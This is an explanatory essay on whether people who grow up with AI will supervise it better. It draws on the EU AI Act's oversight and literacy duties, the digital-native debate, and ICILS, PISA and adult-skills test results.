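# Will future human overseers be more capable of supervising AI?

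## What does it mean to expect later generations to supervise AI better?

Human oversight of AI means that people watch what an AI system does and correct or stop it when it goes wrong. Laws on AI, company policies and many AI safety plans depend on the people who will do this over the coming decades. Many people expect later generations to do it better than anyone can now, because they will have used AI since childhood and will understand it more deeply than today's managers, regulators and engineers, who first encountered it as adults. If this is right, time will partly solve the problem of weak supervision, but if it is wrong, institutions that wait for better overseers may find AI systems harder to check by the time the next generation takes over.

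Employers state this expectation most plainly. In an opinion article for *Fortune*, Goldman Sachs (2025) called the people now entering the workforce "AI natives" and judged them "likely more proficient than previous players ever will be". The bank compared learning AI to learning the piano, since adults who take it up may practise hard but seldom become prodigies. It added that people who came late to computers often still show it decades later in how they type or use a mouse. It expects even junior staff to manage AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, which will require them to describe a task clearly, delegate it and supervise the result.

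Goldman Sachs conceded, though, that supervising takes experience, which takes time to gain. The bank imagined an airline that trusts its autopilot enough to crew some flights with only junior pilots, and asked whether passengers would feel as safe. It answered that they would only if the junior pilots could supervise the autopilot. Having grown up around autopilots would not guarantee that they could.

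An older version of this hope concerned regulators. *There's no such thing as a digital native*, a 2023 Financial Times column carried by the Irish Times, recounts a closed-door meeting on AI policy. One participant thought the challenge "too big" for current regulators and expected the rising generation of digital natives, who were raised with digital technology, to resolve it. The columnist, who had grown up with a computer in the house, called this "alarming wishful thinking". Each generation grows up with technology that is soon replaced, and the columnist saw little evidence that the first digital natives had regulated online industries any better than their elders.

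*The oversight paradox*, a July 2026 essay from the World Economic Forum, argues that overseers will instead become less competent. People keep the ability to oversee a system through practice, it says, and AI now does the work that gave them that practice. The better the AI performs, the more work people hand over and the less they exercise their own judgement. In one example, a lawyer spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by an AI and at some point loses the feel for what a draft has left out. The essay illustrates this effect but does not measure it. The lawyer also once knew how to draft, so the example concerns deskilling, the loss of a skill someone already had. Whether newcomers acquire the skill at all is a separate question, about skill formation, and may have a different answer.

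### Users, overseers and auditors

"Supervising AI" covers several jobs. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when their judgement, a set criterion or the law calls for it. One of the paper's examples is a hospital tool that checks head CT scans for acute bleeding, highlights suspect regions and gives a probability of haemorrhage.

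The user of that tool is the emergency clinician who looks at the highlighted region on a scan and decides whether the patient needs treatment now. An overseer is responsible for monitoring the system's work and correcting or stopping it. In this case, the overseer is the senior radiologist who reviews the diagnoses, finds a bleed that the tool missed and has the report corrected. An auditor works outside the daily operation and checks the system against a standard. The person closest to an auditor in the hospital is the compliance officer, who checks patient reports against the regulations and can order the tool's retraining.

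One person may hold two of these roles, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-generated report on her own patient. But the demands differ. The clinician judges one scan in minutes, the senior radiologist has to notice patterns across many scans, and the auditor may have weeks but only has the records. Claims about AI natives mostly come from watching young people as users. Expecting later generations to supervise AI better means assuming that those observations also apply to the other two roles.

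### The parts of oversight competence

Oversight competence is the ability to tell when an AI system's output or conduct is wrong and to act on it. According to Gaube and colleagues, intervention depends on having enough understanding to see that action is needed and enough control to carry it out. Dividing this competence more finely is useful because growing up with a technology could plausibly improve some parts of it and leave others unchanged.

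The most visible part is operating the tool. The senior radiologist must be able to call up its scores and logs, find the case in question and switch the tool off. She must also know the subject well enough to read a head CT without the tool, because otherwise she has nothing to compare its answer with.

Knowing how the system fails is different from both. A tool's accuracy can drift after installation, for instance when a hospital buys a new scanner whose images differ from those in the training data. An excellent radiologist may not know this can happen, and an engineer who understands drift may be unable to see the bleed on a scan.

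Supervising well also requires calibration, the match between how confident people are and how often they are right. If the radiologist is 90 per cent sure in each of a hundred cases, she should be right in about ninety. An overseer who trusts the tool too much lets its errors through, and one who trusts herself too much overrules its correct answers. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, is a calibration failure. The World Economic Forum essay describes flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots ignored problems that the automation had missed, or followed its faulty prompts. Error rates were around 55 per cent even when the pilots had the information to catch the mistake in front of them. Since they were trained professionals, ignorance of flying probably doesn't explain the errors.

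An overseer who has noticed an error still needs the authority and the will to intervene. In the Oxford Internet Institute's 2026 podcast *The Human Interface*, Johann Laux, who studies the law of oversight, borrows Madeleine Elish's phrase "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system that he or she could not control. Such a person could not be an effective overseer, however skilled. Laux recalls that people first blamed the pilots for two Boeing crashes, until it emerged that an automated system had kept pushing the nose down.

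Strength in one part does not make up for the absence of another. Surface fluency, which is ease in operating a technology without understanding how it works or when it fails, is the first part alone. The evidence Goldman Sachs offered for a generational divide, typing speed and skill with a mouse, is evidence of surface fluency. These are real skills that depend on early practice. They are also what an employer notices first, and a person who has them may well assume they have the other parts too.

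### How the EU AI Act builds competence in

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 makes several of these parts legal duties. The Digital Omnibus on AI amended some of those duties in 2026. This law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of 8 July, entered into force on 27 July, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

Article 14 binds providers, the companies that develop AI systems or put them on the market under their own name. They must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they run. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, lists what the system must enable an overseer to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

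- understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations and monitor it for anomalies;
- stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers knowledge of how the system fails, calibration, and the means to intervene. It covers knowledge of the subject only by implication, through the duty about interpreting output. A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary "competence, training and authority" have each verified it. This rule does not apply in policing, migration, border control and asylum where it is disproportionate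 under EU or national law.

Article 26 binds deployers, the organisations that use the systems. Its second paragraph requires them to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support (European Commission, *Article 26*). The Omnibus did not change this wording, as the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows.

Article 4, on AI literacy, did change. The Act defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding that let people deploy AI in an informed way and be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) compares the two versions. Providers and deployers formerly had to take measures to "ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. They must now take measures to "support the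 development" of that literacy, and a new sentence adds that they need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". The article prescribes no standard training or certificate, according to *AI literacy*, guidance from the Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator. The duty has weakened less than it seems, since the old wording did not require them to measure what employees know either, according to a question-and-answer document on the site of AESIA, Spain's AI supervision agency.

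The literacy duty has applied since 2 February 2025, and enforcement began on 2 August 2026. The duties on high-risk systems, including those in Articles 14 and 26, do not apply yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside products that other EU safety law already regulates. Under Article 111, reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, systems on the market before those dates must comply only if their design changes significantly, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

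None of the three articles contains a test of whether an overseer can catch errors. In the Oxford Internet Institute podcast, Laux describes how an organisation might comply on paper: it appoints somebody, hands over two sheets explaining that bias and errors are bad, and considers the requirement met. Checking whether the instruction worked would mean testing the person afterwards, which is slow and costly. The World Economic Forum essay also criticises Articles 4 and 14 for largely assuming a stable relation between what people can do and what machines can do. These provisions tie competence to training, experience and assignment, not to year of birth.

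### Digital natives, 2001 and 2009

The best-known version of the belief that year of birth does matter comes from Marc Prensky, an American designer of educational games. In *Digital Natives, Digital Immigrants* (2001), he called students "native speakers" of the language of computers, video games and the internet, and their teachers immigrants who might learn the language but would always keep an accent. He estimated that the average graduate had spent under 5,000 hours reading and over 10,000 playing video games, and concluded that students now thought and processed information in a fundamentally different way. He recommended faster lessons with less step-by-step instruction, preferably in the form of games. His company made such games, so he had a commercial interest in this conclusion.

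Most of his examples of the accent are habits of use. Immigrants print out their emails, or telephone to ask whether an email has arrived. They also read the manual instead of assuming that the program will teach them to use it. Reading the manual is a good habit for an overseer, and Article 26 comes close to requiring it, since deployers must use high-risk systems according to their instructions.

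To support the claim about thinking, Prensky cited brain research in *Digital natives, digital immigrants, part II* (2001). Rats in enriched surroundings, for example, showed changes in brain structure after as little as two weeks. Such experiments show that experience alters brains, but not that hours of gaming make anyone a better judge of software. If brains stay plastic for life, as he stressed, an adult newcomer can adapt as well. He also granted that natives have less opportunity to develop reflection than earlier generations had, and reflection is close to what checking requires.

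Eight years later, Prensky gave up most of the divide between digital natives and immigrants. In *H. Sapiens Digital* (2009), he expected the distinction to "become less relevant" once everybody had grown up with digital technology. He proposed "digital wisdom" instead, meaning both the wisdom people gain through technology and good sense in using it. He wrote that many immigrants had it, and named Barack Obama and Rupert Murdoch as examples. This revision shifts the idea away from generations and towards judgement, although he still held that the unaided mind would soon be inadequate for wise decisions. Bennett and Maton (2013) found that most claims about digital natives lacked a rigorous empirical basis, and they rejected digital wisdom as merely a more nuanced version of the same idea.

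### The expectation as an argument

The hope for AI natives has the same structure as Prensky's first claim, with one addition. Set out in full, it needs three premises:

1. Growing up with a technology produces competence with it.
2. The competence it produces is the kind that oversight needs.
3. That competence grows at least as fast as the demands of checking AI.

From these it follows that later overseers will supervise AI better than present ones.

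The first premise is almost trivially true if "competence" includes surface fluency, and this may make the whole argument seem more plausible than it is. The argument therefore depends on the second premise, which Prensky treated only briefly in 2001. He discussed a suggestion that schoolchildren should use only computers they had built themselves, and thought this was well within their capabilities, but nothing in his account of email and games shows that. Children can use a machine for years without learning how it works, and researchers have since measured whether their test results show understanding. The oversight paradox is a problem for an earlier step in the argument, because if AI does the work that would have taught people the subject, more exposure could make them less competent in the relevant way.

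The third premise matters because "better" is ambiguous. The first two premises, if true, mean that later generations will be more competent at oversight, but supervision improves only if their competence rises relative to what checking the AI of their day demands. Figures in the World Economic Forum essay show how quickly that demand can rise. On GPQA, a set of doctoral-level science questions, human experts answer about 65 per cent correctly. The strongest GPT-4 baseline scored 39 per cent in late 2023, and the leading model scored roughly 94 per cent by 2026. An expert could therefore have outscored the best model in 2023 and fallen well below it by 2026 without losing any knowledge. Checking an answer can be easier than producing it, so these scores do not directly measure failures of oversight. Even so, a generation could be more skilled than its parents and still fall further short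 of the skill needed to supervise its AI.

If a premise is false, the argument fails, but its conclusion could still be true. Later overseers might be better for reasons other than growing up alongside AI, such as stricter training or tools that make errors easier to find.

### Age, cohort and period effects

Even a clear finding that young people are better at checking AI would not by itself support the expectation that later generations will supervise it better. In an invented example, people search AI-written reports for errors and are scored out of 100. In 2025, 25-year-olds average 60 and 45-year-olds average 50.

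The gap may be an age effect, which comes from how old people are when they take the test. Eyesight, stamina or free time to experiment might decline between 25 and 45. In that case, the scores of people born in 2000 will fall from 60 to 50 by 2045, when many of them hold senior posts, and supervision will be no better than it was. Or the gap may be a cohort effect, which comes from when people were born and stays with them as they age. Then the same people will still score 60 in 2045, ten points more than 45-year-olds scored a generation earlier. The expectation that later generations will supervise AI better depends on a cohort effect, and on the cohorts born after 2000 doing at least as well.

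A period effect comes from the date of measurement and affects all ages. If a pandemic disrupts schooling and work shortly before the 2045 test and lowers everyone's score by five points, the people born in 2000 will score 55. A researcher who followed only them could mistake the drop for a decline with age, even though they had kept their whole advantage over the people born in 1980.

Repeated surveys that include several birth years help to separate these explanations, but never completely. A person's age is the year of measurement minus the year of birth, so researchers cannot separate steady trends in all three without an outside assumption. Experience also accumulates over a career, so a 25-year-old who does worse than a 45-year-old today may simply have had twenty years less of it.

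## Have students who grew up with computers become better at using and judging them?

People who grew up with computers and the internet are the closest precedent for people who will grow up with AI. International studies have tested them at school for more than a decade, always in the same grade or at the same age, so age cannot explain differences between rounds. If growing up with a technology taught people to judge it, each cohort should be better than the last at telling reliable websites from unreliable ones, because each has spent more time with computers.

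### The early critics

Bennett, Maton and Kervin (2008) examined the evidence for digital natives in *The 'digital natives' debate*, seven years after Prensky introduced the idea. They found that the idea combined two claims, that a distinct generation of digital natives exists and that education must change fundamentally to suit it. The first claim rested on the assumptions that people born roughly between 1980 and 1994 had sophisticated technical skills and that growing up with technology had given them their own way of learning.

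Surveys only partly supported the assumption that young people who grew up with computers are skilled at using them. In a 2004 survey of 4,374 students at 13 American institutions, 99.5 per cent used word processors, and the shares who used email and who browsed the web for pleasure were the same. Only about 21 per cent created their own web content, and many were less skilled than the assumption implied. Among Australian university students, 21 per cent kept a blog and 24 per cent used social networks. Bennett and colleagues concluded that some young people were highly skilled but a significant share were not. They suggested that there might be as much variation within the generation as between generations.

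They found even less support for the claim that this generation learns in a new way. Students who chatted online while doing homework resembled earlier students who did theirs in front of the television, and psychologists had found that switching between tasks can reduce concentration. Individuals also change how they study from one task to the next, so it is doubtful that a whole generation shares one style.

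Most relevant to oversight, Bennett and colleagues argued in their review that a teenager who can find cheats for a computer game does not necessarily know how to assess whether a website is useful for a school project. They cited two classroom studies. In one, from 2002, students grew frustrated when a search gave no instant answer and took whatever came up. In the other, from 2003, middle-school students made hasty and random choices among sources. As the review describes them, neither study compared the students with adults or with earlier students. The studies suggest that frequent computer users can be poor judges of sources, which is a problem for the idea of the digital native, but not that these users were worse than anyone else.

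In their review, Bennett and colleagues explained the idea's popularity by comparing the debate to a "moral panic", a sociologist's term for public alarm that exceeds the evidence. Writers announced a break with the past in dramatic language and accused teachers who doubted them of being lazy or out of touch. But Bennett and colleagues criticised dismissive sceptics as well as uncritical believers, and they called for proper research without declaring the digital native disproved.

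Later reviewers were less cautious. In *The digital native*, Selwyn (2009) reviewed published research in information science, education and media studies and found young people's use of technology "varied and often unspectacular". He objected to the assumption that either technology or youth makes people skilled. Paul Kirschner and Pedro De Bruyckere called both the digital native and the young multitasker myths in the title of a 2017 paper. Julian Fraillon's research brief *Digital Natives* cites that paper among those that criticised the lack of scientific evidence for the concept and warned that public discussion had turned it into a myth.

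The idea that growing up with computers makes people better at using them is partly true. In *The myth of the digital native* (2020), Rebecca Eynon described a nationally representative British survey that she and Ellen Helsper had analysed ten years earlier. Younger people had more kinds of technology at home, turned to the internet first for information and felt more confident using it. But education, experience and gender also helped to explain these patterns, and there was no clear break between generations. Eynon also reported on a survey of over 25,000 children aged 9 to 16 in 19 European countries, carried out from 2017 to 2019. The children were consistently good at operating devices and dealing with other people online, but their ability to find their way through information was much more uneven.

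Eynon added that the belief in digital natives can itself do harm. Some schools do not teach the full range of digital skills because they assume children already have them, and many parents and teachers feel they have nothing to offer. The harm is greatest for children whose families cannot make up for this.

Most of the early evidence covered what young people owned, what they did online and how skilled they felt. Researchers had to test them to find out whether they could judge what they read.

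### Falling scores in computer and information literacy

The International Computer and Information Literacy Study (ICILS) is the main international test of this kind. The IEA, an association that runs comparative studies of schools, gave it to eighth-grade students, mostly aged 13 or 14, in 2013, 2018 and 2023. Thirty-four countries took part in the 2023 round. Students do tasks on a computer, such as downloading a file sent in a chat, producing a simple document, or explaining why a website might not be credible. The IEA places all results on a scale it set in 2013 so it can compare rounds.

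The scale has four levels. Students at Level 2 can gather and manage information for basic, explicit tasks and make a simple product with a conventional layout. Students below Level 2 can do basic operations and simple tasks when told exactly what to do, but they do not evaluate information or make decisions about it independently. Fraillon treats Level 2 as the minimum sufficient level, and the European Union wants fewer than 15 per cent of students to fall below it by 2030.

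In the seven countries with comparable results for 2013 and 2023, the share of students at Level 2 or above fell by an average of 11 percentage points. The fall was statistically significant in six of the seven. Over the same decade, the share of students who said they used computers or similar technology at school every day rose by an average of 39 points.

The 39-point rise is less certain than the 11-point fall because the IEA changed its question. In 2013 it asked students about computers, while in 2018 and 2023 it asked about information and communication technologies, a broader category. Some of the rise may come from this change, and Fraillon did not report whether the increases were statistically significant because of it. Reported daily use still rose by about 19 points between 2018 and 2023, when both questionnaires used the broader term.

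The group of countries is also small and doesn't represent the world, since six of the seven are European and the other is South Korea. A second comparison, from 2018 to 2023, covers eight other countries and the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia. The share of students at Level 2 or above fell by an average of 5 percentage points in that group. Changes in test timing can easily distort such comparisons. Italy, for example, tested students near the start of the school year in 2018 and near the end in 2023.

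American students did worse too. Their average score in computer and information literacy fell from 519 in 2018 to 482 in 2023, according to *U.S. Eighth-Graders' Scores Decline on International Assessment* (2024), a release from NCES, the US government's education statistics agency. A quarter did not even reach Level 1. Peggy Carr, who then led the agency, noted that these students were born when the iPhone was launched, and that one might have expected them to find such a test easy.

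The ICILS trend compares eighth-graders in 2013, born around 1999, with eighth-graders in 2023, born around 2009. Prensky would have called both groups digital natives, so the trend is no evidence that people who grew up without computers would have scored higher. But the second group had more exposure at school and did worse, which bears on the first premise of the hope for AI natives, that growing up with a technology makes people competent with it.

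### Opening a link and judging a website

Level 2 tasks still mostly involve handling information, and the tasks that require students to judge it are at Levels 3 and 4. The table compares the two kinds of task in ICILS 2023. The middle column gives the average across countries, and the last gives the lowest and highest national results where Fraillon reports them.

| Task | Students who succeeded | Range across countries |
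|---|---|---|
| Open at least one of two links in a document | 94% | not given |
| Download a file from a chat message | 87% | not given |
| Open both links | 73% | not given |
| Name one sign that a crowd-sourced website is or is not credible | 32% | 6–72% |
| Describe at least one way to check that a website is reliable | 24% | 7–52% |
| Find evidence of how two articles on one topic differ in bias | 19% | 6–39% |
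| Name one sign that a website advertising a product may not be credible | 16% | 1–50% |
| Describe two ways to check that a website is reliable | 4% | 0–10% |

The gap between 94 per cent and 24 per cent is the clearest available measure of the difference between students' basic skill with computers and their judgement, though it probably overstates that difference somewhat. Opening a link takes one action, while the judging tasks require students to explain something, and a 13-year-old may sense that a website is dubious without being able to say why. But an overseer often has to give reasons for overruling a system, and someone who cannot name any way to check a source will find it hard to check one that looks respectable.

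Students' results on these tasks differ greatly between countries. The share who could describe a way to check a website was 52 per cent in one country and 7 per cent in another. Schools, languages and home backgrounds also differ, so we can't tell from these results why some students did better. But the differences do show that poor judgement is not inevitable among people born around 2009.

Putting the skill in the curriculum has not been enough. Thirty of the 34 countries told the IEA that their curriculum explicitly emphasises evaluating the reliability of sources, and the other four said theirs does so implicitly. In the United States, a larger share of students than the international average said teachers had taught them to do research online, which includes judging whether information is reliable. Yet the country's overall score was no different from the average.

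Students are much more confident than these results justify. On average, 84 per cent said they could judge at least moderately well whether to trust information on the internet, but only 24 per cent could describe a way to check a website. At least 60 per cent of all students were therefore confident in their judgement but unable to describe a single check.

This is evidence of poor calibration, but only a rough measure of it. ICILS asked students one general question about trust, not how sure they were of each answer. "Moderately well" is also a low standard, and students can interpret it as they like.

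The students' confidence may have some basis. Fraillon divided 30 countries into three groups of ten by how confident their students were. The more confident groups generally did slightly better on the judging tasks, though the gap between confidence and success was large in all three. Because this compares countries, it does not show whether confident students judge better than their less confident classmates.

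Fraillon suggests that students may overrate themselves because they handle basic tasks well and believe they belong to a generation of natural experts. He did not test this explanation, but if it is right, people who grow up finding machines easy to use may see less need to check what the machines produce.

### Reading and mathematics in PISA 2025

Checking what a computer produces also takes reading, some mathematics and patience. The Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA), run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), tests 15-year-olds in reading, mathematics and science. About 760,000 students in 91 countries and economies took part in 2025. The OECD reported in September 2026 that average scores in its member countries, which are mostly rich, fell by 28 points in reading and 22 in mathematics between 2015 and 2025. One student in five was a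 low performer in all three subjects, up from 16 per cent in 2022.

The OECD equates these falls with about one and a half years of learning in reading and just over a year in mathematics. The conversion is rough. According to the OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025*, students around this age gain about 20 points a year on average, but estimates range from about 10 points in Serbia to about 25 in the United Kingdom. Science scores fell less, by about 7 points over the decade, and did not change significantly after 2022.

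The reading result matters most for oversight because PISA's definition of reading includes evaluating texts and reflecting on them, according to the OECD's *What is PISA*. Between 2018 and 2022, students' performance fell most on tasks that involved long texts or required them to evaluate information or combine several pieces of it. It fell least on tasks that only required them to find a single fact. By 2025, the decline was more even across types of task, though students still had particular difficulty with long texts. Much of what an AI system produces is text that looks finished, and an overseer has to evaluate it, which these students found increasingly hard to do.

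The OECD also measured "hasty reading", in which students answer quickly and wrongly. The reading test begins with short, simple statements that measure how fast and accurately students read. The share of hasty readers on these items rose from almost 7 per cent in 2018 to 11 per cent in 2025, though the OECD's online summary says it nearly doubled to 9 per cent. Hasty readers are a small minority by either count. But quick wrong answers also became more common in the rest of the reading test, while students reached more of the questions. Students seem to have become more inclined to guess at a hard question rather than leave it unanswered.

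Future overseers will probably come from the stronger students, whose scores in reading and mathematics have also fallen. According to the OECD's *Multidimensional student learning in PISA 2025*, the reading score at the 75th percentile, the point that a quarter of students exceed, fell by 27 points between 2015 and 2025, while the score at the 25th percentile fell by 38. In mathematics, the falls were 23 and 32 points respectively. But the share of students reaching the two highest levels in science stayed at about 7 per cent.

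The OECD also asked students how they deal with sources. In OECD countries, 46 per cent said they both check the credibility of sources and trust scientific evidence more than common sense. Another 37 per cent said they check sources but then rely on common sense. These answers are self-reported, and ICILS gives reason to doubt how well students can carry out the checks they report.

### Did growing up with computers cause the decline?

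Mathias Cormann, the OECD's secretary-general, said that more screen time and less reading for pleasure "have gone hand in hand with ...". Internazionale ran the Reuters report quoting him under a headline that made the stronger claim that screen time caused the decline, *Teen reading slumps to worst this century due to surge in screen time* (2026). Andreas Schleicher, who directs education at the OECD, said "We cannot say for sure" before suggesting that skimming social media might weaken the ability to deal with complex texts.

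The pandemic is an obvious alternative explanation. Students in the 2025 round were 10 or 11 when it began, about the age at which schools move from basic reading to more demanding comprehension, and students in the 2023 ICILS were about the same age. The disruption could have set these students back for years without affecting later cohorts. Mathematics scores fit this explanation fairly well, since they stayed near their 2003 level until 2018 and then dropped sharply.

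The pandemic explains the decline in reading less well. Reading scores peaked around 2012 and were already falling before the pandemic. Countries that closed their schools for longer also did not consistently do worse afterwards. Between February and June 2020, Sweden had no school closures, while Costa Rica closed its schools for around 20 weeks. Sweden's reading score fell by about 21 points between 2022 and 2025, but Costa Rica's did not change significantly. This comparison does not rule out an effect of the pandemic, which also disrupted attendance and habits, but the length of closures explains little by itself.

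ICILS cannot settle the question because only one round took place after the pandemic began. The 11-point fall from 2013 to 2023 and the 5-point fall from 2018 to 2023 come from different sets of countries, so subtracting one from the other does not show how much of the decline happened before 2018.

Students may be scoring lower because they make less effort on tests that do not count towards their grades. In most countries, they reported making less effort on the PISA test in 2025 than in 2018 or 2022. To check whether tiredness explained the decline, the OECD's *Trends in reading scores over three PISA cycles* compared students randomly assigned to take reading in the first hour with those assigned to the second. Tiredness should have made the decline steeper in the second hour, but more often than not it was steeper in the first.

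That check would miss students who try less from the start, so the OECD also looked at "straightlining", where a student ticks the same answer to every statement in a list even when some contradict others. Straightlining was somewhat rarer in 2025 than in 2018, which suggests that students had not become more careless in general. Low effort may still explain part of the decline, but probably not most of it.

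Part of the fall in ICILS results could come from changes in the devices students use. ICILS tests students on computers, and a student who does nearly everything on a phone may get little practice with files, documents and several open windows. This would still count against the idea that growing up with digital technology produces general competence, since skill with phones would not have carried over to computers. Unfamiliarity with computers also would not explain why students who could open a web page did not know how to check it.

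Young people also use their devices differently now. Between 2022 and 2025, more students reported spending over an hour a day on social networks or video games, and fewer reported looking up practical information or creating digital content. An extra hour of use in 2025 was therefore probably spent differently from one in 2015, which a count of hours doesn't show.

Even within a single year, device use is associated with better results in some cases and worse results in others. According to the OECD's *International launch of PISA 2025* (2026), students who used devices for learning at school had better science results, up to about five hours a day, after which results began to fall. Students who used devices for fun in class had much worse results. PISA also found that the relation between AI use and scores depends on what students use AI for. These are associations and do not show that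 device or AI use caused the differences. A student who cannot follow the lesson may start playing a game, and a well-run school may both teach better and use computers more.

Many other things changed in the same years. Teachers in a separate OECD survey reported spending 16 per cent of class time keeping order in 2024, up from 13 per cent in 2018. The share of fourth-graders absent at least once every two weeks rose from 10.7 per cent in 2019 to 14.8 per cent in 2023. The OECD concludes that many small forces combined, including digital habits. Since ICILS tasks also require reading, the general decline in reading may have lowered computer literacy scores too, regardless of how students used computers.

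Scores rose in some countries where children also grew up with phones and the internet, which suggests that the technology alone doesn't determine the outcome. Türkiye's scores rose in all three subjects over the decade, including by about 34 points in reading and 62 in science, and Chinese Taipei also improved in all three.

This evidence does not show that computers harmed students' judgement. Using them may even have helped, and disrupted schooling or weaker reading may have outweighed the benefit. But if other factors can cancel the benefit for a decade, institutions cannot count on it when they plan who will oversee AI.

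### The computational problem-solving test

One part of PISA 2025, a new OECD test of computational problem solving, does not fit a simple pattern of decline. It asks students to build things with digital tools and learn as they go. Each student works through two long units of steadily harder tasks. They write programs by fitting together ready-made blocks of commands, or run experiments on a computer model to find out how its parts affect one another. Tutorials, worked examples and feedback are available throughout.

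Students at the bottom of the scale mostly explore the screen without a goal. At Level 1 they can make a small change to a simple program, and at Level 2 they can instruct a program to repeat an action. At Level 3 they combine a wider range of commands into a working program and run basic controlled experiments to infer how two factors are related. According to the Scottish Government's *Programme for International Student Assessment 2025*, students at this level begin to have the skills to tackle more demanding problems independently. At Level 4 their solutions may still contain small bugs, while students at Level 6 write efficient programs without problems.

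In OECD countries, 64 per cent of students reached Level 3 or above, including 26 per cent who reached one of the two highest levels. About 22 per cent were at Level 1 or below. The OECD describes Level 3 as a useful benchmark but has set no official minimum for this test.

A student who changes one input at a time to see what a model does is investigating how a system behaves, and a student who fixes a faulty program has found and corrected an error. Both tasks are closer to an overseer's work than opening a link is. Most 15-year-olds in these countries can therefore do more than tap and scroll, contrary to what some critics of the "digital native" idea conclude.

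The test also appears to measure something partly separate from schoolwork. Within countries, scores in computational problem solving correlate with reading at 0.69 and with science at 0.76, where 1 would mean that students ranked identically on both. Science and mathematics are more closely correlated, at 0.88. In Hong Kong, Macao, Malaysia, Brunei and the Philippines, over 70 per cent of students did better on the new test than their science scores would predict. Reading scores could therefore fall without an equal fall in the ability to work with programs and models.

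No one knows whether that ability has risen, because no earlier cohort took the new test. ICILS includes an optional test of computational thinking, which also involves breaking down problems and refining programs built from blocks. The American average on that test fell from 498 in 2018 to 461 in 2023. Because this is a different test and a single country, the decline doesn't show whether the ability has risen or fallen elsewhere, but it is a reason not to assume that students are getting better at programming while they get worse at reading.

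The new test also differs from most oversight in the feedback it gives. A student who builds a faulty program can run it, see that it fails and try again with the help of a tutorial. A person judging a website, a legal summary or a medical report usually gets no such signal, because the text reads just as smoothly when it is wrong. Skill at learning from feedback therefore helps an overseer where feedback is available, as it is for much software, but is less useful where an error may stay hidden for months.

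Knowledge of the subject has to fill that gap, and many of the students who did well on the new test lack the basics. Almost two-thirds of students reached Level 3 in computational problem solving, but only half of all students also reached Level 2, the OECD's baseline, in reading, mathematics and science. More than a fifth of those who could build a working program were therefore below the baseline in at least one core subject. Students below the science baseline struggle to interpret simple data or to find the evidence for a claim in a graph. They might get a program to run but be unable to tell whether its results make sense.

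## Are younger adults more skilled than older ones, and are more of them experts?

The school tests compare groups of teenagers with each other, but an organisation that needs an overseer chooses among adults of different ages. Younger people do well in that comparison. The best evidence is the OECD's Survey of Adult Skills, which tests people aged 16 to 65 in literacy, numeracy and problem solving. The first cycle ran between 2011 and 2018, and 31 countries and economies took part in the second, in 2022 and 2023.

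### Younger adults lead in problem solving

The problem-solving test in the first cycle required people to use a computer. An OECD report on the results, *Adults, Computers and Problem Solving*, found that performance was strongly associated with age, even after allowing for other factors, and also with general cognitive proficiency. About 40 per cent of adults reached the higher levels in the Nordic countries and the Netherlands, but only about 20 per cent in Ireland, Poland and the Slovak Republic.

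In the United States, adults aged 16 to 44 did better on this test than those aged 45 to 65, according to NCES's *Highlights of PIAAC 2017 U.S. Results*. In numeracy, people aged 25 to 44 also outscored the older groups, but those aged 16 to 24 did not. The youngest adults therefore had an advantage with computers but not with numbers, as one would expect if growing up with a technology makes people better at using it.

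In 2023 the OECD instead tested adaptive problem solving, the ability to reach a goal when no method is obvious and the situation may change along the way. The table combines the OECD averages with more detailed results from the *Survey of Adult Skills 2023 PIAAC National Report for England*. Level 1 and below count as low proficiency, and Level 4 is the highest level.

| Age | OECD average score | England, average score | England, Level 1 or below | England, Level 4 |
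|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16–19 | 259 | 267 | 12% | 4% |
| 20–24 | 265 | 270 | 14% | 8% |
| 25–34 | 262 | 271 | 15% | 9% |
| 35–44 | 255 | 261 | 20% | 6% |
| 45–54 | 246 | 251 | 26% | 4% |
| 55–65 | 233 | 244 | 31% | 2% |

Across the OECD, people aged 25 to 34 scored an average of 29 points higher than people aged 55 to 65. The standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread, is 47 points. If scores in both groups follow a bell curve with that spread, a randomly chosen person from the younger group would outscore one from the older group about two times in three, so age alone is an unreliable guide to which of two people is more skilled.

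The gap also varies by country. The OECD's *Adult problem solving skills* reports a gap of 14 points in Sweden and more than 50 in Estonia, while younger and older adults in the Slovak Republic scored about the same. People of the same age in all three countries grew up during the same decades of technical change, so year of birth can't fully explain the gap.

Even the younger groups did not score very high. On average, 5.0 per cent of adults reached Level 4 and another 27 per cent reached Level 3, according to the OECD's *Literacy, numeracy and adaptive problem solving among adults in 2023*. Finland had the largest share at Level 4 (13 per cent), and the share was below 1 per cent in six countries, including Italy and Korea.

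Adults at Level 2 can cope with a change in the problem if someone points it out, or if it is obvious and is the only change. Adults at Level 4 can adapt to unexpected changes that are not obvious, even when they have to rethink the whole problem. An overseer faces this harder kind of problem when a medical tool slowly loses accuracy after the hospital buys a new scanner. In England's strongest age group, nine people in ten scored below Level 4.

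### Why the two problem-solving scales cannot be compared

The survey cannot show whether young adults in 2023 solved problems better than young adults a decade earlier, because the two tests measured different abilities in different sets of people.

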